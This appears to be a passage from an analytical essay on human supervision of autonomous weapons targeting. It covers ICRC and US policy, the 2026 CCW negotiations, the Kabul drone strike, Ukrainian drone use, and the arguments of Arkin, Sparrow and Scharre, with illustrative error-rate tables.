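No rule in Additional Protocol I or the ICRC's study requires a person to approve each attack. The ICRC wants far tighter regulation than most military powers do, but its representative told government experts in Geneva that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon. People must instead control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The ICRC regards this as existing law, because users already have to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do.

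Singapore objected on practical grounds to stricter proposed wording that would have required people to be able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Its delegate said that air defences may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. This is a strong objection for defences against incoming missiles, but it does not apply to a drone that searches farmland for an hour.

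The duty to verify can still require an operator's approval in a particular case. If the drone has a working link, the operator has a second source of evidence, and the situation isn't urgent, asking the operator is a feasible way to check the target. A commander who skipped that step to save effort would struggle to show that they had done everything feasible. But the obligation depends on circumstances, so an army can weaken it by buying drones that have no link to an operator.

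### The American directive

US policy is more specific than the treaty about how armed forces should build and approve such weapons, but it does not require case-by-case approval either. *DoDD 3000.09* requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have said that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that the level varies between weapons and situations. A commander can exercise this judgement without hands-on control, by choosing the area, time and class of target before launch.

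The directive's testing duties address several of the failures described earlier. The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. It must complete engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for further input. Engineers must retest it after later changes to confirm that safety features still work. These requirements are sound, but the directive sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials, so a great deal depends on what senior officials accept as enough.

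An autonomous weapon needs senior approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

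The exemptions matter because they cover much of what armies already use:

- semi-autonomous weapons, including drones with last-mile guidance
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people
- similar supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

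A Phalanx gun on a ship falls under the second exemption, while the drone that searches farmland for armoured vehicles needs the full review. Software that only recommends targets to an officer is not itself a weapon, so it largely falls outside the directive, even though a false positive that the officer accepts can kill just as many people. The directive does not prohibit any category of autonomous weapon, but it makes approval harder to get, which is a safeguard as long as the reviewers are independent and have good test data.

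### The April doctrine and the June memorandum

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets but did not publish the new version. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future describes an expected shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

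That would greatly change the supervisor's role. Someone who monitors actions that software has started may have only a veto, instead of the power to approve each attack. But the chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. The doctrine cautions against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and includes new material on reducing civilian harm. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war. This whole account relies on one news organisation's reading of an unpublished document.

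A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This may accurately describe current AI tools, but it is not a legal limit, since the directive allows autonomous weapons that pass review.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The order does not require the Pentagon to keep or drop the phrase about appropriate human judgement.

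The White House's broader policy is to speed up the use of AI and remove what it calls unnecessary barriers, but all AI that national security agencies adopt must also be designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Robustness means keeping up performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which is close to the opposite of brittleness. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and correct it as needed. A drone with no radio link would have difficulty meeting that standard in flight, unless officials counted the limits set before launch as enough control. The White House also wanted standard AI testing methods within 120 days.

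The memorandum also requires that no supplier be able to block, disable or secretly alter a system that troops depend on. This followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use the technology in any way the Pentagon considered lawful, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). A military has good reason not to let a vendor switch off its equipment in a war, but this means that restrictions on autonomy have to come from the government's own rules.

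The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. By early December there was no public sign of a revised directive, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, mentions none. Officials may have finished it without releasing it, but the 2023 directive remains the public standard. The Pentagon plans to have the new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to unite its scattered drone programmes, working by October 2027.

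### The text that experts agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met for a total of 30 days to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the result would be binding. The group adopted its report on the night of 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed.

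Much of the argument was about whether "control" should come before or after "human judgement". Earlier drafts, including the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), called for "human judgement and control". The chair proposed changing this to "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate supported the change because the old phrase could suggest continuous human control of a weapon, and noted that people can also exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Greece preferred the original but accepted the new wording on the understanding that humans exercise the control.

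The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, later summarised the agreed text in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also an automatic transcript. He said the text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. On predictability, he said it requires that "the use and anticipated effects" of the weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". This does not guarantee that a weapon will perform well. An officer may understand that a drone makes many mistakes in snow and still be unable to say which vehicle it will hit.

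The July draft was more detailed. According to the ICRC, it would have prohibited using weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it called for tests in realistic and variable conditions and for "adequately predictable and reliable" selection of targets. Austria complained that a few delegations had secured last-minute deletions and changes, some of them fundamental, so the draft is an unreliable guide to the final wording.

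States also read the result differently. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said before adoption that "control and human judgment" does not create a legal standard beyond existing law or require constant direct control. Canada did not regard the listed measures, such as limits on a weapon's area and duration, as existing obligations. The ICRC's representative took the opposite view, that all the measures are required, though their details can vary.

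### Who wants a treaty and who does not

The ICRC wants a binding treaty with two rules that the July draft lacked. One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or that have people as their target profile. The other would restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. The second rule would prevent errors such as an attack on a bus that no longer carries soldiers, but a recogniser could still mistake a harvester for a tank.

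It also sought to restore a limit on the number of engagements. If a whole fleet shares a flaw, that limit could matter more than any general statement about human control, because it caps the damage done before someone notices the flaw.

A growing number of states are ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. By August 2026 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70, including 66 members of the convention. Austria argued that another mandate only to discuss the issue would resolve nothing, and that the world needed legal clarity before national interpretations multiplied.

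Russia's delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for new preventive restrictions or prohibitions. Russia holds that humanitarian law already applies in full, and that human control is important but each state should choose its own form of it. Russia also claims that such weapons could reduce harm to civilians. That is possible where they are more accurate than the alternative, but the delegate offered none of the test results needed to support the claim.

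The United States has favoured voluntary commitments, and in 2023 it launched a non-binding political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. At the experts' final session, it proposed wording to tie the use of autonomous weapons to the law of armed conflict, and Canada supported the proposal. Anews reports that the United States and Russia both opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate.

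Nearly everyone agrees that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for obeying it. Opponents of a new treaty conclude that existing rules are enough. Supporters reply that such general rules let each state decide for itself how predictable a weapon must be. Their argument is a good one, because the terms "feasible" and "doubt" are vague. A treaty could set clearer limits, but it would bind only the states that joined.

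### The November compromise

The CCW's review conference in November 2026 gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. They will then recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The new mandate goes further than the old one, which covered only the elements of an instrument, but states left its legal force undecided.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reports. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. In October, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution, to support a call for such negotiations. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had named the Assembly as a possible place to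 negotiate a treaty if CCW states could not agree. States could begin there without American or Russian consent, but a treaty would not bind either country if it refused to join.

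## The argument for human-supervised targeting, premise by premise

Neither Additional Protocol I nor American policy requires a person to approve each attack, so people who think armies should work that way have to show that it gives better results than the alternatives. Their argument has four premises:

1. Recognisers fail in ways that their makers cannot list in advance.
2. A supervisor catches enough of these failures to matter.
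3. The military cost of supervision is bearable.
4. What remains is better than any feasible alternative.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If makers could list every failure beforehand, for example, an army could write a rule against each one and send the drone out without human supervision.

The supervisor has to be better if the failures are rare. In the earlier example, the better supervisor prevented 1.6 wrongful attacks on a clear day and 9.6 in snow, and she lost 2.7 correct attacks on either day. If it snows on a share *s* of days, she prevents an average of 1.6 + 8*s* wrongful attacks a day. If the two harms count equally, she is worth having when it snows on more than about 14% of days. If a wrongful attack is twice as bad as a lost target, she is worth having even where it never snows. The supervisor who mostly defers prevents only 0.4 + 2*s*, so even with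 wrongful attacks counted as twice as bad, he is worth having only if it snows on almost half of all days. Snow here stands for any condition the engineers did not prepare for, and if they can't list those conditions, they don't know *s*.

### Whether makers can list the failures

A recogniser can fail in a place that its training data covered. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate parts of Europe. As engineers adjust the model, they keep each change that improves its European score. Some of those changes may make it worse in the tropics, and the engineers don't notice because they don't test it there.

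Scharre describes two ways to keep control of an autonomous system. Operators can predict where it will fail and avoid using it there, or they can correct it once it starts to fail. If nobody can list the failures, prediction is unreliable and operators have to rely more on correction.

Makers can test a weapon much more thoroughly when its task is tightly bounded. Scharre accepts that commanders may be able to manage the risks of very simple autonomous weapons in limited, controlled settings. Simmons-Edler and colleagues count the radar-seeking Harpy, which Israel deployed in the late 1980s, among the older weapons that behave predictably. Target-recognition models trained by machine learning can be narrow too. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian companies that train small models on small datasets so they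 can retrain them quickly as the battlefield changes. A drone that looks for one model of tank in one sector in September needs far fewer trials than one meant for every season and terrain.

The trials still have to measure the right error, which is attacking the wrong target. In the September 2026 test of last-mile guidance described in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, drones from seven companies each had to fly two kilometres and hit a moving vehicle. Six companies passed by hitting the target in at least two of three attempts. A module that hits half the time would pass such a test half the time. More importantly, the ministry mentions no tractors or buses that a drone could have attacked instead. Such a test is reasonable for a weapon whose target a person has already chosen, but its results are not evidence that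 the software could choose a target itself.

Some mistakes also remain when the recogniser labels everything correctly. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, notes that children sometimes climb on decommissioned tanks in playgrounds, and that a warship may be so badly holed that its whole crew is busy keeping it afloat. The labels "tank" and "warship" would be correct, but attacking in either case would be wrong. More training images would not help much, because whether an attack is wrong depends on the situation, and nobody can list every situation.

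The premise is therefore strong for weapons that use machine learning to recognise targets on land. It is weaker for weapons that attack only radar transmitters or fast missiles, because fewer harmless things resemble those targets.

### Whether a supervisor catches enough

In the experiments on automation bias, West Point cadets resisted bad advice much better than Holbrook's participants did. Scharre gives two real cases in which a person caught an error nobody had planned for.

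On 17 April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo, the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at coordinates where headquarters expected a Serbian mobile radar. The weapons officer steered it using the picture from its infrared sensor. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar.

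In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

A programmer could have written a rule for either case, but only after thinking of it. Wood and Rebera make the stronger claim that people cannot fully reduce this kind of judgement to rules, because otherwise engineers would probably have programmed it already. Engineers may not have got round to writing some of the rules, but a supervisor would still have an advantage in a new situation even if rules could capture all of this judgement. The two cases show that supervisors sometimes catch such errors, but not how often, because people rarely write about supervisors who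 noticed nothing.

A supervisor can still be useful after missing the first error. People failed to prevent either of the Patriot shootdowns in 2003, but Scharre notes that they quickly regained control and kept the mistakes from growing into mass fratricide. When a whole fleet shares a flaw, being able to stop further errors may matter more than any single veto.

### The Kabul strike

People also kill the wrong person without using a recogniser. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. CIVIC, a group that campaigns to protect civilians in war, lists the youngest as Hayat, aged two, and Malika and Somaya, both three.

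Lt. Gen. Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that he blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs. These errors occurred over eight hours in which American forces watched Ahmadi from the air, The Intercept (2021) reports. Kaufman and Liebermann's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* says Said also found evidence that children were at the site two minutes before the launch.

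Eight hours is far more than the 20 seconds or two minutes in the earlier examples. In Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, Said defended the team by pointing out that he had weeks to study data they had to absorb in hours. But extra time helps only if somebody uses it to look for evidence that the target is wrong. A team that already believes it is following an attacker can spend the whole day collecting what looks like confirmation.

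Said warned against drawing wider lessons from what he called a "very unique" strike, which the team carried out quickly and under serious threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues instead that the strike raises profound questions about the methods behind American drone strikes in general. Said is right to the extent that one strike can't establish an error rate. But the causes are less unusual, since the crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg also held on to a wrong belief while contrary information was available.

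According to the published accounts, people chose this target and no software proposed it. The strike is therefore evidence of how well people choose targets on their own, and it sets a low standard for a machine to beat.

### Arkin's case that machines could do better

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, argues that robots may eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. His main reasons are:

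- A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target.
- Its sensors may become better than human senses.
- It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge.
- It need not distort new evidence to fit an old belief, as people under stress do. Arkin cites the Vincennes.
- It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.

In an earlier article on ethical autonomy, Arkin sets the standard for robots as doing better than human soldiers, even if they still make mistakes. If robots met that standard, refusing to use them would mean accepting avoidable civilian deaths.

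Arkin also limits his claim more than some of his supporters do. He expects success "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow military situations where robots work alongside people. He describes his own prototype, tested in simulation, as baby steps. He calls recognising soldiers who are out of the fight a profound unsolved problem, and he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. His argument supports doing the research, but not fielding today's narrow classifiers without supervision.

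Several of his reasons also apply to supervised weapons. An operator 100 kilometres away is in no more danger than the drone, so she can hold fire too. Even if the weapon feels no fear, a frightened commander at headquarters may set its firing threshold at 0.5. Better sensors and combining evidence faster would help a supervisor as much as they would help an unsupervised drone.

Arkin judges machines against human soldiers, a choice of standard that Sparrow considers a crucial step in the debate. A machine that outperforms an unaided soldier might still do worse than the same machine with a human supervisor. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of 100 harmless vehicles each arrangement would attack.

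| Who decides | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 10 | 15 |
| Software alone | 5 | 30 |
| Both must agree, and their mistakes are independent | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Both must agree, but the person rejects only 20% of the software's mistakes | 4 | 24 |

In familiar conditions, the software meets Arkin's standard, and adding a person still reduces errors. In unfamiliar conditions, the software and a supervisor who defers to it make more mistakes together than a person working alone. Supervision is therefore worth little unless the supervisor judges independently, and requiring both the supervisor and the software to agree will always miss some real targets.

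The person's contribution may also shrink as software improves. Scharre uses chess as his model because teams of people and computers once played better than either could alone. But he notes that when players have only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person adds nothing and may introduce errors, and he expected the same to become true of longer time limits as computers improved. War is harder for software than chess because the rules are not fixed and much of the relevant information is hidden. Even so, the supervisor's contribution should be measured regularly.

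Software that looked for children might have helped in Kabul, if it could have found the evidence that Said's review did. Arkin makes a similar proposal, that robots monitor the conduct of everyone on the battlefield. A program that can only delay attacks would avoid most of the danger of one that starts them, because a false alarm would only cause a delay, which wouldn't endanger lives unless the target was about to kill someone.

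### Whether armies can bear the cost

Sparrow gives the military reasons for doing without an operator. Remote control uses a lot of satellite bandwidth, which limits how many drones can fly at once, and an enemy in a major war would attack the satellites early. Submarines have to stay silent to survive, which limits their contact with an operator. Air combat may require decisions faster than people can make them.

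Jamming is already a daily problem in Ukraine, where many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, according to the Hindustan Times. Last-mile guidance partly solves this problem while still letting the pilot choose the target before the link fails. If the drone locks on at 500 metres and flies at 30 metres a second, it hits about 17 seconds after the pilot last saw the target. A family could reach the target in that time, but much less can change than during an hour's unsupervised search.

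Litnarovych, a reporter for the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, quotes the head of The Fourth Law, which sells a guidance module for drones, as saying that the module makes strikes two to four times as effective. The Hindustan Times gives the company's figures as two to five times, and says the module adds 10% to 20% to the cost of a drone. If the module only doubled the hits and added 20% to the cost, each hit would still cost 40% less. The seller makes these claims without published trials to support them, and they concern hits on targets that people have chosen.

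Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and September, but does not give the starting number. It says a human still decides whether to strike. Soldiers will decide mission by mission whether to use the function, according to РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

The number of attacks also looks like an obstacle. Hodunova (2026), in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*, reports the ministry's count of 105,800 successful drone strikes in January and 200,218 in June. The June count averages one strike every 13 seconds. The ministry says the targets were verified, but it is reporting on its own side's success.

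The number of people needed to approve every strike is the rate of attacks multiplied by the time each decision takes. At two minutes each, nine or ten people on duty around the clock could have approved all of June's successful strikes. Even if there were ten attempts for every success, it would take about 93. Ukraine already uses far more people than that, because pilots steer the largest share of the drones it orders. The total number of attacks is therefore a weak argument against supervision. Sudden bursts are harder to supervise. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and each decision takes ten seconds, at least four people must be on duty.

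Automation can also make approval quicker and easier. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence minister announced that an interceptor drone had destroyed a Russian Shahed attack drone in an engagement that was 95% automated, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). The operator still had to click once to approve it. An approval that takes a second is tolerable here partly because a Shahed has nobody aboard.

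Long-range attacks are a harder case. The Hornet, an American-made one-way drone, can fly more than 200 kilometres. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an unnamed defence source who said that Ukraine had used over 10,000 of them in three months, most with AI guidance and targeting. Nick Brown, an analyst at the defence publisher Janes, says that Ukraine can launch hundreds towards a rough area and let AI direct them onto the military targets they find (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*).

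That resembles the example of the drone over the farmland and is hard to reconcile with the ministry's statement about human decisions. The ministry may have been talking about other drones, or may count the launch as the decision to strike. None of these accounts gives the share of Hornet attacks in which a person saw the target first.

An army that supervises every attack may fear falling behind an opponent that doesn't. Russia has already sent drones with no link to an operator into Zaporizhzhia. But unsupervised weapons waste ammunition. In the snow example, the better supervisor kept more than nine one-way drones from hitting the wrong vehicles. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that governments, unsure how much such weapons will change a war, may overestimate them for fear of investing too little.

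The drawback of human supervision is therefore acceptable where a communications link lasts long enough for someone to choose the target, but it may not be for deep strikes, submarines or sudden salvos.

### Whether limits do more than a supervisor

An army could instead restrict where and for how long a weapon can attack, and what kinds of target it can attack, then let it operate without human supervision. Wood and colleagues argue that whether using a weapon is permissible usually depends more on the context and the limits on its use than on the system itself.

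The earlier example of 100 contacts in snow allows a comparison between a geographical limit and a supervisor. Suppose the commander excludes the land beside the village, where 30 of the 35 civilians and 10 of the 60 enemies are. The recogniser still finds 90% of enemies and mislabels 30% of everyone else.

| Arrangement | Wrongful attacks | Correct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither limit nor supervisor | 12 | 54 |
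| Supervisor who mostly defers | 9.6 | 51.3 |
| Supervisor who checks well | 2.4 | 51.3 |
| Limit only | 3 | 45 |
| Limit, and a supervisor who mostly defers | 2.4 | 42.8 |
| Limit, and a supervisor who checks well | 0.6 | 42.8 |

The limit alone does much better than the deferential supervisor and almost as well as the good one. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and it stays in place when the radio link is jammed. But it also prevents nine correct attacks, and it depends on knowing where the civilians are. If 15 of them drive into the permitted area after launch, the limit alone allows 7.5 wrongful attacks. Adding the good supervisor reduces that to 1.5.

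The argument is therefore much stronger as a case for using both limits and a supervisor, because limits stop the foreseeable errors and the supervisor can respond to what changes after the limits are set. It is weak as a case for replacing limits with a supervisor.

"Any feasible alternative" also includes other weapons. If an army without drones would shell the same village with unguided artillery, even a poorly supervised drone may kill fewer civilians. The drone may be worse if the army would instead wait for the tanks to leave. The comparison depends on what the army would do without drones, which its public statements may not reveal.

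### Whether a person must answer for each killing

If a machine never mistook a civilian for a soldier, a supervisor would have no errors to catch, and the four-premise argument would fail. Some people would still object because they believe a person must be accountable for each killing.

This objection is partly about accountability. When a drone kills the wrong person, someone should have to explain why and face punishment if the explanation is bad enough. The objection is also about the act of killing. Sparrow argues that whether a killing is murder depends on concepts such as intention, rights and justice, which he doubts any computer will be able to apply in the foreseeable future. He accepts that the theoretical case against these weapons is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still thinks it is strong enough to support a ban.

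Arkin agrees that a human must always bear responsibility for a weapon's use. He doesn't conclude from this that someone must approve each attack, since a commander can answer for the decision to launch. Artillery commanders already answer for their decisions to fire at an area without seeing who is in it.

Human control also doesn't guarantee that anyone faces consequences. But it can let investigators explain why a particular person was killed, which matters even when nobody is punished. Said found no violation of law in Kabul and did not recommend criminal discipline. Still, interviews with 29 people in his investigation showed what they had believed. If a drone had chosen Ahmadi by itself, a commander could have explained why it was flying over Kabul, but perhaps nobody could have explained why it picked him.

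In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) challenges the idea that a weapon is unacceptable because it isn't human. One claim he examines is that a combatant who decides to kill must suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. That demand seems too strong, because it would also condemn a remote operator who is safe and feels nothing.

The moral argument can also lead to more civilian deaths. If the perfect machine would spare ten civilians a month whom people would kill by mistake, requiring human decisions means those ten die. Anyone who defends the principle has to either accept such deaths, however many there are, or say how many would be too many.

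The moral argument doesn't justify every form of supervision. An operator who spends five seconds accepting the label "armoured vehicle" can give little more reason for the attack than the software could. A commander who studied the area all morning may be able to give a better one. The argument therefore supports a well-informed human decision, but doesn't settle whether that decision must come at the last step. It also doesn't apply to destroying a missile, since no one is aboard.

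### Five cases

The premises vary in strength from one use to another.

| Case | Failures nobody has listed | What a supervisor can catch | Cost of waiting | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence at sea | Few for very fast missiles, more for slower ones | Little in 30 seconds | Possibly the ship | Automatic fire within tight limits, with a person who can switch it off |
| Drone hunting tanks in an emptied area | Many, but few people to harm | Surrenders and people who return | Some tanks escape | Tight limits, with approval while the link works |
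| The same drone near a town | Many | Buses, tractors, homes near a real target | Some tanks escape | Approval of each attack, and no attack without it |
| Weapon aimed at people | Many, and a person's status can change in seconds | Some surrenders, fewer wounds | Some fighters escape | A human decision each time, or a ban |
| Weapon whose link has been cut | The same as before the cut | Nothing | Depends on the jamming | Finish an approved attack, otherwise break off |

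**Missile defence at sea.** Automatic fire is easiest to justify against objects that fly faster than any crewed aircraft nearby. The Gettysburg's crew mistook Super Hornets for anti-ship cruise missiles, and a system set to fire automatically at slower missiles could make the same mistake without anyone deciding to fire. A ship might fire automatically at missiles above that speed and require human approval for the rest, unless the salvo is too large for its crew to handle.

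In the emptied area, constant observation and a short time limit provide most of the safety, and the observers can usually approve attacks too. If jamming is heavy, a commander could reasonably accept a few minutes of autonomous attack on tanks, but only while the evidence that civilians have left is recent.

The four premises are strongest near a town, where harmless vehicles far outnumber tanks. At Zaporizhzhia, a person looking at the drone's picture could have refused to attack propane tanks beside an apartment building, though requiring human approval would not have corrected the drone's aim.

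For weapons aimed at people, Sparrow warns that a robot might not be able to tell whether a soldier separated from his comrades is gravely wounded or lying in ambush. A person watching grainy video may also fail, as Kabul suggests, so supervision is a weaker safeguard here than its supporters would like. The moral argument is strongest for these weapons, and the remaining risk is a good reason to take the ICRC's proposed ban seriously. Drones already attack people on a large scale. Ukraine's defence ministry says Ukrainian drones killed or seriously wounded 193,500 Russian soldiers in roughly the first half of 2026, though it doesn't separate attacks by pilots from those partly carried out by software.

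When a drone loses its link, whether it should continue depends on how much the person decided beforehand. It can finish the attack if it is 300 metres from a tank its pilot chose, but if it has found nothing, it should not start selecting targets itself near civilians. If jamming cuts off 40% of drones before anyone can choose a target, a rule to break off means launching about two-thirds more drones to make the same number of attacks. An army can reduce the number of extra drones it needs by using other links. Russia has used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam, and mesh networks in which nearby drones relay each other's signals.

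### Where the two sides part

Supporters and critics of autonomous weapons partly agree. Scharre accepts that these weapons could lawfully attack military vehicles in some limited situations, such as undersea, where there are no civilians. Arkin wants robots used only in narrow situations and alongside people. They differ mainly over how to treat a machine that does better than people on average but fails unpredictably. Scharre gives great weight to the rare disaster in which a whole fleet fails, while Arkin gives more weight to the civilians whom soldiers kill in ordinary fighting.

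A trial could test part of this disagreement by presenting the same scenes to software with limits, people without software, and people supervising the software, including conditions that the engineers had not seen. If software alone attacked no more harmless vehicles than the supervised system did, even in the new conditions, that would be strong evidence against the second premise. If supervisors kept catching errors that the software missed, the case for removing them would be much weaker. The trial would also need tired supervisors and jammed links, since testing only rested officers with complete information would bias the results in favor of supervision.

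Arkin has said that governments should ban the technology if it cannot reduce collateral damage. Field records showing that unsupervised weapons harmed more civilians than comparable supervised ones would count heavily against his position.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, arguing that they could not meet legal standards and would remove non-legal safeguards for civilians. Better test results could answer the legal objection, at least for some targets, but they would not settle the second objection or persuade someone who believes that a person must be accountable for each death.

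Officers who doubt that their forces can supervise targeting and still hit enough targets would need different evidence, such as how often jamming cuts the link before a pilot can choose a target, and how many more hits result when the software chooses instead. Ukraine and Russia probably have much of this data, and both have reasons to keep it secret. Outsiders often can't even tell whether a pilot or the software chose the target. Investigators learned what the Zaporizhzhia drones' software did because its makers had left the computer unencrypted, a mistake that other manufacturers can easily avoid.
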